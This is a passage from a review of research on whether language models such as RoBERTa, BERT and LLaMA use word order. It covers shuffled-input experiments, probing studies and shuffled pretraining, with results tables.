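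The 98.7% figure in the abstract is lower than a guesser would score with 100 attempts per pair. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this measure approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows, and that finding the successful shuffle requires knowing the right answer.

The same applies to the wrong answers that became right. On the first part of ANLI, a harder entailment dataset, RoBERTa labelled 45.6% of intact pairs correctly, yet 89.7% of pairs had at least one shuffle that it got right. On MNLI, pairs that flipped in this way received the right label in only 38.3% of their shuffles, barely more than guessing would give, so the flips mostly reflect labels that vary from one shuffle to the next rather than any benefit from scrambling.

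The better evidence is the 70.7% figure for sentence pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly before shuffling. This is more than twice the chance rate, but well below what a true bag of words would give. It corresponds to about 0.44 on the sensitivity score above, close to the figure for RTE. Older networks behaved more like bags of words. InferSent, a recurrent encoder, kept the right label in 84.2% of such shuffles. Neighbouring word pairs that survive the shuffle explain only part of the result. RoBERTa and similar models did better when more of these pairs survived, but they still gave the right label about 66% of the time when almost none did.

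### What the classifiers relied on instead

To find out what the models used instead of order, Pham and colleagues examined the film reviews that RoBERTa still classified correctly after each of five shuffles, about 65% of the development set. They identified the most influential word in each review with LIME, a method that hides words and measures how the classifier's confidence changes. When that word was positive, such as "thrilling", the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one word is enough to classify at least 60% of the dataset. However, their sentiment dictionary contained only about 57% of the most influential words, and the estimate seems to assume that the rest behave the same way.

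In tasks with two texts, the models matched similar words between them. For example, one QNLI question is "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?", and the accompanying passage says that Phillips "managed Apollo from January 1964". Fifteen of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads linked similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy on the selected QNLI examples from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%.

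This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the shuffles are, because the sentences were intact and only the model changed. It suggests word matching accounts for about half of the model's advantage over guessing on ordinary questions. The noun swaps show how word matching fails. When the question became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa still classified it as answered by the passage, with a confidence of 0.99.

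### Confidence on meaningless input

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested classifiers on text with no sensible reading. Some of their nine transformations rearranged the words, for example by sorting them alphabetically. Others deleted, repeated or replaced words. They argue that a reliable classifier should repeat the answer it gave for the original text only as often as chance would predict, and should have little confidence in any answer it gives.

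RoBERTa usually kept its original answer after the words were sorted alphabetically. It did so for 79.1% of MNLI pairs, 83.3% of film reviews and 88.3% of question pairs. Its average confidence fell only from 98.3% on intact MNLI pairs to 94.6% on transformed ones. When a single word copied from one Quora question replaced the whole of the other, RoBERTa labelled the two as duplicates in 98.9% of cases.

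One reply is that these classifiers must always output a label. A film-review classifier has to choose "positive" or "negative", and "positive" is the sensible choice for a jumble of words that includes "thrilling". Gupta and colleagues treat their transformed texts as containing no information about the label. That is too strong for sentiment, because the words remain after sorting. High confidence may also be reasonable if the words alone predict the label well.

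The reply works less well for tasks where one label can serve as a refusal. In QQP, a model could reject a scrambled question by answering "not duplicate", but the models that Pham and colleagues tested usually did not switch to that answer. Half of the examples already had that label, so for 83.2% of all answers to stay the same, at least 66% of the true duplicates must have kept the label "duplicate".

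Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, but RoBERTa still gave 80% to 82% of rearranged MNLI pairs the same label as the originals. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold identified only 58% of the meaningless MNLI examples and 29% of those from QQP. Adding an extra "invalid" label and training on transformed examples worked much better. The resulting model identified 97.1% of the meaningless MNLI examples, while its accuracy on intact ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%.

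Sinha and colleagues got a similar result by training RoBERTa to spread its probability evenly over the three labels for scrambled pairs. The training did not reduce accuracy on intact pairs, but it cut the share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle from 98.4% to 32.8%, roughly what a model would score by giving every scrambled pair the same label.

Models can learn to recognise scrambled text with little downside, but this does not show whether they use syntax on intact text. A model can detect a scrambled sentence from odd neighbouring words alone, so it may reject such sentences and still classify normal ones by keywords.

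### Scrambled text as unfamiliar input

Scrambled sentences are also unlike the text these models were trained on, so either result is hard to interpret. If the label stays the same, the model may be relying on the words alone only because it can no longer use their order. If the label changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than a task that requires word order.

Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, removed most of the strangeness of shuffled input with a retrained shuffle, fine-tuning and testing BERT on shuffled text. They reshuffled the training text for every pass through the data. BERT had still been pretrained on intact text, whereas *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, by Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, re-examines work in which the pretraining text was also shuffled. With the retrained shuffle, accuracy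 on QNLI fell from 90.6% to 86.2%, which Hessel and Schofield report as a 4% loss. On CoLA, a correlation score that is 0 for guessing fell from 50.7 to 14.3.

A plain test-time shuffle hurts performance far more. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) shuffled every sentence in the GLUE validation sets, not just one per example. They then used GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, to search for the most probable order of the shuffled words, and gave the reordered sentences to the same BERT classifiers.

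| Task | Intact | Shuffled at test time | Reordered by GPT-2 | Intact (Hessel and Schofield) | Retrained shuffle (Hessel and Schofield) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 79.8% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 86.2% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 92.6% | 86.7% |
| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 68.4% | 60.4% |

On the first three tasks, scores fall by 11 to 18 points when the input is shuffled only at test time, but by only four to six when the model is also fine-tuned on shuffled input. Most of the larger drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliar input. Ordinary fine-tuned BERT clearly does worse when every sentence is scrambled, which weakens the claim that it is insensitive to word order. But the smaller drop strengthens the complaint about the benchmark. A model can reach 86% on QNLI without fine-tuning on any question in its proper order,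 so a score of 86% is not evidence that a model uses syntax.

The overall loss is small, but the loss is larger on some kinds of sentence. On GLUE's diagnostic examples, the same correlation score fell from 31.7 to −4.3 for double negatives and from 61.8 to 46.1 for quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Such sentences are evidently too rare in the main tasks to affect the average much.

Hessel and Schofield also see a practical use for these results when copyright or privacy prevents researchers from releasing documents but allows them to release word counts. BERT can work from the counts if software first arranges the words in a random order. With counts alone, BERT predicted which Reddit posts would be controversial with 64.1% accuracy, compared with 65.2% with full text. At detecting offensive posts, it scored 83.4 with counts and 84.1 with full text on a measure that combines precision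 and recall.

Word counts don't guarantee privacy, however, because software can often put the words back in order, as GPT-2 did above. When Hessel and Schofield added random noise to the counts to provide a formal guarantee, BERT's score on offensive posts fell to 59.5 or lower.

### Rebuilding the sentence

Another reply is that a scrambled sentence can still have a meaning. People can often work out the original sentence, and a model that did the same would be using syntax rather than ignoring it. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, give the example "Is chasing two balls the cat". Only the cat can be doing the chasing, because balls do not chase and "is" needs a singular subject. In "Sam beats John", only the order identifies the winner. The researchers trained a language model, T5, to restore scrambled sentences. It correctly reordered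 94.8% of sentences of the first kind but only 50.6% of the second, about what guessing between the two names would give.

Chen and colleagues then compared how easily each sentence's order could be restored with how consistently RoBERTa classified the sentence before and after scrambling. Across seven tasks, RoBERTa was more consistent on sentences that were easier to restore, but the estimated effect of 1.87 is uncertain, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67. On film reviews, RoBERTa almost always gave the same answer however hard the sentence was to restore, which fits a classifier that relies on sentiment words. On RTE, its consistency was close to chance for the sentences that were hardest to restore.

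In ordinary English, the words largely determine their order. Whitammer and colleagues found that when GPT-2 was given the preceding text and the next seven words in no particular order, it assigned the true order the highest probability of all 5,040 in 83% of cases. This does not show that BERT rebuilds sentences internally, and it cannot do so fully, because reordering the words with GPT-2 raised BERT's MNLI accuracy from 65.5% to 79.4%.

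To test whether people can do the task, Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts on textual entailment, one of whom was a linguist. One expert labelled 58.1% correctly and the other 37.8%. The researchers had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score on this set was 100%. A fairer comparison uses the pairs that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly when intact. On those, the better expert scored 64.9%, not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7% on unselected pairs, and the other scored 41.1%.

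Gupta and colleagues report a wider gap. Crowd workers who tried to reconstruct transformed texts chose the right entailment label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for the originals. But many of the transformed texts had words deleted, repeated or replaced, so the result understates how well people do when only the word order changes.

### Fine-tuning for order sensitivity

If ignoring word order lowers models' scores, making them more sensitive to it should raise those scores. Pham and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa. They first fine-tuned it to distinguish real sentences from ones with two random words swapped, and it reached about 95% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on each GLUE task in the usual way.

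| Task | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Benchmark accuracy before | Benchmark accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

Apart from RTE, the average gains are tiny, though Pham and colleagues present the outcome as an improvement on every task except film reviews. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the score rose from 80.6 to 80.8. The extra training may also have mainly taught the models to react to ill-formed text, rather than to use order in deciding the label. Either way, models with very different sensitivity to order get almost the same benchmark scores. This supports the claim that the scores are a poor measure of how much models use syntax, but it is not evidence that using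 more syntax would have helped much on these tasks.

### Large language models

Larger models have also shown little sensitivity to word order in some tasks. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) tested whether models can work out what speakers in stories mean, for instance when they use irony or metaphor. When the words in the stories were scrambled, the best models kept reasonable accuracy on most tasks, but not on metaphors.

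Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, asked whether such models succeed by rebuilding the text. They gave Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Flan-T5 science questions with two supporting facts. The larger LLaMA 2 model answered 55% correctly without the facts and 90% with them. Shuffling the words within each fact made little difference to accuracy. Yet when the researchers asked the models only to restore the shuffled facts, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%.

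*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) notes that a scrambled sentence can have more than one valid order. A strict score may therefore understate models' ability to unscramble sentences. But Mehrafarin and colleagues report that the failed attempts often changed the meaning or even the words. Removing the answer's keywords from the facts, by contrast, lowered the larger LLaMA 2 model's score by 15 points. These models seem to have used the facts much as RoBERTa used the QNLI passages, by matching words.

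In other tasks, models depend strongly on order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual BERT-type models on filling in missing words, the task they learned in pretraining. Full scrambling reduced their accuracy from 44.3% and 32.5% to almost zero, although some of that loss comes from the text being ill-formed. *Word Order's Impacts* (2024) found that ChatGPT's continuations deteriorated more after heavy scrambling than after light, and concluded that the model uses word order.

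Models can use word order and still use it poorly. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) had models choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. They were right 87.9% of the time overall, but only 71.6% when the two sentences contained the same words. People's accuracy fell less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. Models can also react to order where it should not matter. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that rearranging the answer options in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy even in the strongest models it tested.

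In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models work through problems in the normal way. They then shuffled all the words of each model's reasoning and made the model answer without reasoning any further.

| Model | Mathematics, intact | Mathematics, shuffled | Programming, intact | Programming, shuffled | Science, intact | Science, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
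| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 58.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 31.1% | 71.2% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 63.5% | 27.2% | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers treat reasoning more like an unordered set of constraints than a proof. The programming results count against this as a general claim, and the differences between subjects can be explained more simply by whether shuffling leaves the answer intact. The answer to each mathematics problem is a single whole number, which usually appears in the reasoning and is still there after shuffling. Hiding that number in the unshuffled reasoning reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. A program is itself an ordered text, so shuffling the reasoning breaks up any draft of the program it contains.

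## The view that models encode order and that shuffling hides it

According to the third explanation, models do represent word order, but shuffling ordinary sentences rarely reveals it. We can work out who did what from the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" alone, because onions do not chop chefs. The order in "the chef chopped the onion" only confirms this. Shuffling the sentence keeps the same words, so a model can still give the right answer even if it normally uses order as well.

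Suppose a model predicts who did the chopping by adding two scores, one for the meanings of the words and one for their order. A positive total means the chef and a negative total means the onion.

| Input | Word meaning | Word order | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | +2 | +3 | +5 | Chef |
| The same words, scrambled | +2 | 0 | +2 | Chef |
| The onion chopped the chef | +2 | −3 | −1 | Onion |

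In this model, word order carries more weight than meaning and decides the answer whenever the two disagree. Scrambling "the chef chopped the onion" still does not change the answer, so a shuffle test on similar sentences would suggest that the model ignores order. Only sentences in which order and meaning disagree, such as "the onion chopped the chef", can show that order carries more weight.

### How often the words are enough

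Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2023), in *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses*, measured how common this redundancy is. They took the subject, verb and object from clauses in real English and Russian text, removed the clues from order and grammar, and asked people which noun was the subject. People were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. A classifier that did a similar task in 30 languages had a median accuracy of 87%. The researchers estimated that the English figure would be about 94.7% if pronouns were counted, since many pronouns show their role by their form, as "he" and "him" do.

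These accuracies may overstate the share of clauses in which the words are enough, because a guess between two nouns is right half the time. If all the errors in English came from guessing, people guessed on 22% of the clauses and the words were enough in only 78%. If the errors came from clauses whose words suggest the wrong noun, the share is 89%. Either way, word order is redundant for this purpose in most clauses. The difficult clauses often describe one person acting on another, as in "Sam beats John".

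### Nouns in unexpected roles

If a model represents who did what, its vector for "chef" should differ between "the chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef". Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) tested this in BERT and GPT-2 in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. They took 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from sentences with grammatical annotations. They trained a probe for each layer of each model to tell subjects from objects using only the noun's vector at that layer. They trained another probe on the models' initial vectors, which contain neither context nor position.

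This last probe also sorted the test nouns into typical subjects, which it classified as more likely to be subjects than objects, and typical objects. Most nouns in ordinary text had their typical role, and for these the probes were accurate at every layer. For nouns in the other role, the early layers mostly reflected the typical role, and the probes became accurate only after the middle layers. Average accuracy over all the nouns would have been high at every layer, hiding this change.

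The other words in the sentence might still have revealed a noun's role, since an onion is probably the subject in a sentence that also mentions crying. So Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object in real sentences, producing pairs like the two about the chef and the onion. They used only pairs of nouns that were both singular or both plural, so the verb still agreed with its subject. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. Both versions contain the same words, so the difference in classification can only come from order.

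English subjects usually come early in the sentence, and a probe could use that without any finer information about grammar. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. The new probes remained accurate for nouns in typical roles but were close to chance for nouns in atypical ones. Rough position is therefore probably not enough. The check is imperfect, however, because in a clause as short as "the chef chopped the onion", moving both nouns two places can reverse their order.

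These experiments show that the vectors contain information about roles that could only have come from word order. But a probe can read information that the rest of the model doesn't use, so BERT may still label a review or a pair of questions without using this information.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

BERT and GPT-2 learned from text in its normal order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how much pretraining depends on that order. They pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia, after rearranging each sentence so that no word kept its original place. In other versions, they rearranged whole runs of two, three or four words.

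They also trained two models for comparison, one on intact text but without position embeddings, and the other on words drawn at random from the whole collection. The second model could learn how common each word was but not which words tend to occur in the same sentence. They then fine-tuned every model on normal text. The table gives accuracy on five GLUE tasks and on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because some words have changed places.

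| Task | Intact text | Words shuffled | Four-word runs shuffled | Intact text, no positions | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 77.6% | 66.9% |
| RTE | 73.6% | 68.5% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 53.7% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| MRPC | 89.1% | 86.1% | 86.9% | 72.8% | 70.6% |
| MNLI | 86.1% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 89.7% | 94.3% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

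Shuffling the words lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Even on PAWS, which its creators designed to require word order, the drop was under five points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mostly because models learn which words occur together, not because they learn grammar.

The loss may be this small because the tasks don't need order, or because the models learned to use order during fine-tuning, when the text was intact. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning text and tested the models on intact text. Accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and on QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions, but noticeably on the other tasks, and most on RTE, PAWS and CoLA, the grammaticality task. Accuracy also fell for the models pretrained on shuffled text, so they had evidently learned something about order from intact fine-tuning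 text. Part of the drop may come from the mismatch between shuffled fine-tuning text and intact test text. On three tasks, the model pretrained on intact text did worse after shuffled fine-tuning than the one pretrained on shuffled words, probably because the mismatch affected it more.

To test for grammar directly, Sinha and colleagues also trained probes to identify, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. On English web text, the probes found 80.4% of these links in the model pretrained on intact text and 69.3% in the one pretrained on shuffled words. But they found 74.2% in the model pretrained on random words, which could not have learned how words combine. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model learned grammar in pretraining.

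Another test, which needed no probe, hid the verb in a sentence and compared the probabilities that the model gave to its singular and plural forms. In each sentence, another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The model pretrained on intact text was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the model pretrained with four-word runs shuffled and 59.0% for the one pretrained with single words shuffled. Guessing would give 50%. Pretraining on shuffled text had therefore damaged the models' grammar far more than their GLUE scores suggest.

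A critic might object that a model could learn to put shuffled words back in order and so acquire normal grammar. Sinha and colleagues answer that it would recover only the most probable order, whereas a sentence's meaning depends on the actual order. For example, it would turn the shuffled words of "the onion chopped the chef" into "the chef chopped the onion".

### How order survived the shuffling

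In the table, the model trained on intact text without position embeddings did much worse than the one pretrained on shuffled words. This is puzzling, because it isn't clear why positions should help a model whose training text is in random order.

Positions help partly by indicating which words belong to the same sentence. Sinha and colleagues tested this by training a model on text with words shuffled across the whole stretch that the model reads at once, which mixes the sentences together. This model did worse than the one trained on text with words shuffled only within each sentence, but still much better than the one without positions.

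Abdou and colleagues found that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order, which is another part of the answer. They first tested the frozen models on intact sentences. In one test, a linear classifier used the final vectors of two words to predict which word came first. In the other, a linear model predicted a word's position in the sentence. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in position that it explains.

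| Pretraining | Which word came first | Position in the sentence (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact text | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Words shuffled | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| Intact text, no positions | 50.2% | 0.03 |

The classifiers in the table learned from 10,000 word pairs. With 2,000 or 5,000 pairs, accuracy for the model pretrained on shuffled words was 65% to 66%. The algebra of attention predicts the result for the model without positions.

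The model received intact sentences along with position embeddings, so the classifier behind the 71.8% result may only have read off each word's position. The result is therefore not evidence that the model had learned normal English word order from shuffled text. It does show that the model carried positions through to its last layer, and Abdou and colleagues identified three features of the training text that could have made positions useful.

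The main source of order left in the shuffled text is how software prepares text for RoBERTa. It splits uncommon words into pieces, so "typesetting" might become "type" and "setting". Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. A model can predict a hidden piece better if it looks at the neighbouring pieces, and it needs positions to find them. Abdou and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled before or after the splitting, and the position embeddings retained more order when the shuffling came first.

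Shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. If we shuffle n words completely at random, each pair of neighbours has a 1 in n chance of remaining neighbours in the same order. This is 5% for a sentence of 20 words and 20% for a sentence of five. Requiring every word to move can raise this chance. "Cats chase mice" has only two permitted rearrangements, "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase", and each preserves one of the original pairs.

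The last source of order is sentence length. Some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", and others of long ones. Only long sentences have a thirtieth word, so that position is a clue to which words are likely. Abdou and colleagues confirmed this with small models trained on randomly drawn words. The position embeddings showed a pattern when short and long sentences had different word frequencies, but not when all sentences had the same frequencies.

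Most of this surviving order is local. When Abdou and colleagues probed for grammatical links, the model pretrained on shuffled words came closest to the model pretrained on intact text for links between adjacent words. The shuffled-text model's attention was also more concentrated on neighbouring positions, even in the first layer, than that of the model without positions.

### Tasks on which shuffled pretraining costs more

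Abdou and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of questions about what a pronoun or blank refers to. The table shows accuracy for all tasks except CB, ReCoRD and MultiRC, whose scores combine precision and recall.

| Task | What the model must do | Intact text | Words shuffled | Intact text, no positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
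| ReCoRD | Fill a gap using a news passage | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande | Decide what a pronoun or gap refers to | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense twice | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
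| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC | Find all correct answers about a passage | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

On the first six tasks, the average gap between pretraining on intact text and on shuffled text is 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 on the tasks that Sinha and colleagues used. On COPA and MultiRC, it is only 1.75 points. But MultiRC is more sensitive to shuffling than that gap indicates. Its score on a stricter measure, which requires every answer to a question to be right, fell from 21.9 to 15.0.

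The pronoun tasks show why order can matter so much. One example is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader needs to know from the word order that Sid did the explaining, because the names give no hint. On WSC, pretraining on shuffled text left the model no better than the one without positions. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, it removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

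All these models saw sentences in normal order during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not make up for what they had missed in pretraining. This weakens the claim that pretraining on normal word order matters little, but it does not change the original result on GLUE. Sinha and colleagues suggested that their findings might be due to undemanding tests.

The GLUE results also do not show how well a model would do after pretraining with no order at all. The shuffled text still contained some order, and the model without positions could not use order during either pretraining or fine-tuning, so its low scores combine the effects of both.

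### Local and global order in text

The surviving word pieces raise a broader question about scale. A shuffle of words moves every word but leaves the letters inside each word in order. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, measured these two effects separately. For global order, they computed how far the characters of a text moved:

IDC = (1/k²) Σⱼ |p′(j) − p(j)|

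Here k is the number of characters, and p(j) and p′(j) are the positions of character j before and after the change. Reversing "abcd" moves its letters by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, which gives 8/16 = 0.5, the maximum. They measured local order with chrF-2, a score of how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive. An unchanged text scores 1.

| Version of "The scholar is typesetting." | Movement of characters (IDC) | Surviving character pairs (chrF-2) |
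|---|---|---|
| "scholar typesetting is The." | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Shuffling words moves characters a long way but preserves most neighbouring character pairs, while flipping neighbouring characters moves them only slightly but breaks many pairs. Clouâtre and colleagues fine-tuned several kinds of model on intact GLUE data and tested them on 50 versions of it, including the original. They shuffled words, word pieces or characters, individually or in longer runs, or flipped neighbouring ones. Accuracy correlated strongly with the number of character pairs that survived and only weakly with how far the characters had moved. For RoBERTa, flipping 10% of the characters with their neighbours hurt performance about as much as shuffling all the word pieces.

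The same pattern appeared in models that read single characters, so it cannot be due only to misspelled words no longer matching the model's vocabulary.

This gives only limited support to the view that models encode order. It shows that shuffling words leaves much of the useful structure in place, and that a small loss after shuffling words does not mean order is unimportant at every scale. But the order of letters mainly determines which words are present, and a bag of words preserves that information too. Clouâtre and colleagues draw a conclusion less favourable to this view, that a bag of words may be enough for much of GLUE.

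Their tests of position embeddings distinguish the models more clearly. Setting the embeddings to zero changed the GLUE score of a transformer without pretraining by only about two points in either direction, so that model was working much like a bag of words. A pretrained RoBERTa did much better with its position embeddings than without them, even on perturbed text. Learning to use positions may require more text than a single GLUE task provides.

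Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, repeated the experiment with three multilingual models, eight tasks and more than 120 languages. They fine-tuned the models on intact English and tested them on perturbed text in the other languages. Local order was again the better predictor of accuracy. For most of the languages, the evidence comes from only one task, matching sentences with their translations. None of the other tasks covers more than 15 languages.

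The results had two exceptions. On PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, moving words mattered even when local order survived, because the two sentences in a pair use nearly the same words. Models were also less sensitive to local changes in text written in Chinese characters. Scrambling the letters of "water" might give "rtawe", but the Chinese word for water is a single character, which cannot be scrambled.

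### Scrambled text inside newer models

Two studies from 2026 examined how shuffling affects the internal representations of language models. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched Llama and Gemma models for units that respond mainly to one language. These units were either individual neurons or sparse features, which a separate network extracts from the activity of many neurons. They identified the units once with intact text and once with shuffled words, then divided the number of units found both times by the number found at least once.

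For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, Japanese and Korean, this overlap was often above 0.7. If both searches found equally many units, an overlap of 0.7 means that about 82% of them survived the shuffle. Overlap was lower for the sparse features of several languages in the Latin alphabet. Writing a language in a different script reduced overlap much more than shuffling did, typically to below 0.3.

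The units that survived shuffling also mattered more for predicting text. Verma and colleagues disabled units in a small Llama model and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Disabling the Hindi units that survived multiplied perplexity by 2.79, while disabling those found only in intact text multiplied it by 1.08. For English, the figures were 1.12 and 0.96. They infer that order-sensitive signals are largely redundant for generating text.

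That result counts against the view that order is important inside these models, but only for a narrow set of units. A text's language seldom depends on word order, so we should expect units that track it to keep tracking it after shuffling. Other parts of the model could still respond strongly to order.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found such a response in vectors for whole sentences. They studied 16 models, from BERT to Llama and Mistral models with seven billion parameters. For each model, they averaged each sentence's word vectors at the next-to-last layer and measured the distances between these averages. They then correlated one model's distances with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models ranked the sentence pairs by similarity in the same order.

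When both models received intact sentences, the average correlation was 0.47. The table shows the results when one model received a changed version.

| Input to the other model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words, scrambled | 0.22 |
| Content words and negations only, scrambled | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing a sentence therefore reduced the similarity much less than scrambling its words. At the first layer, however, scrambled sentences gave nearly the same correlation as intact ones and a higher one than paraphrases, so the models initially represented little more than which words were present. Through the middle layers, the correlation for scrambled sentences fell further below that for intact ones, while the correlation for paraphrases moved closer to it. This resembles what Papadimitriou and colleagues found in BERT and GPT-2, where roles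 that depended on word order could be decoded only from later layers.

We cannot tell from the drop to 0.22 which kind of order the models represent. Some of it may be due to unfamiliar input, especially as Wu and Khosla also removed the punctuation. Changes in order that kept the sentences grammatical had much less effect. Giving one model "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president" barely changed the correlation, and reversing the order of two sentences in a short story had little effect either.

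Changes to negation did have a large effect, reducing the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, but they also replaced words. For example, "Nobody is riding the bicycle" became "A person is riding the bicycle". Wu and Khosla argue that the replaced words cannot fully explain the effect, because it was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle layers.

Pooling is one likely reason that swapped roles are clear in BERT's vectors for single nouns but almost invisible in Wu and Khosla's measure. Papadimitriou and colleagues examined each noun separately, while Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors for all the words in the sentence. When "doctor" replaces "president" as the subject, the vectors for the two nouns may change in opposite directions, so the average may hardly move. Wu and Khosla's measure also compares each sentence with many unrelated ones, and a sentence about a president and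 a doctor stays far from one about a bicycle whoever gives the advice. The average could still contain enough information for a classifier trained to separate the two versions, even though swapping the roles barely changes these distances.

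## What shuffling the input can and cannot establish

Researchers have used shuffled input to argue for each of the three explanations. They can do so partly because "shuffling" refers to several experiments that measure different things. These experiments differ in how they rearrange the elements and in whether the model is trained on the rearranged sequences or only tested on them. The table shows the main ways to rearrange eight elements recorded one minute apart, from 9:01 to 9:08.

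| Design | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 becomes | What a drop in performance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle, drawn afresh for each sequence | 6 3 8 1 5 2 7 4 | The model used order at some scale |
| Shared permutation | 3 8 1 6 4 7 2 5 in every sequence | The model benefits from having neighbours side by side |
| Shuffle within windows of four | 3 1 4 2 7 5 8 6 | The model used fine-grained order |
| Shuffle of intact blocks of two | 5 6 1 2 7 8 3 4 | The model used order over longer distances |
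| Reversal | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | The model used direction |
| Events move with their timestamps | 6 (9:06), 3 (9:03), 8 (9:08) ... | The model relied on places in the list, not on recorded times |
| Events move, timestamps stay | 6 (9:01), 3 (9:02), 8 (9:03) ... | The model used order from either source |

Most of these shuffles can be applied either at test time only or with the model retrained on the shuffled input. Applying the same permutation to every input is informative only if the model also trains on it, because otherwise the model cannot learn where each element has gone. Reversal preserves the distance between any two elements. A model that copes with reversal but not with a full shuffle probably uses which elements are close together but not which comes first.

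### The test-time gap and the retrained gap

Let A(intact, shuffled) be the accuracy of a model that trains on intact sequences and is then tested on shuffled ones, and likewise for the other combinations. Two differences summarise a shuffle test:

test-time gap = A(intact, intact) − A(intact, shuffled)

retrained gap = A(intact, intact) − A(shuffled, shuffled)

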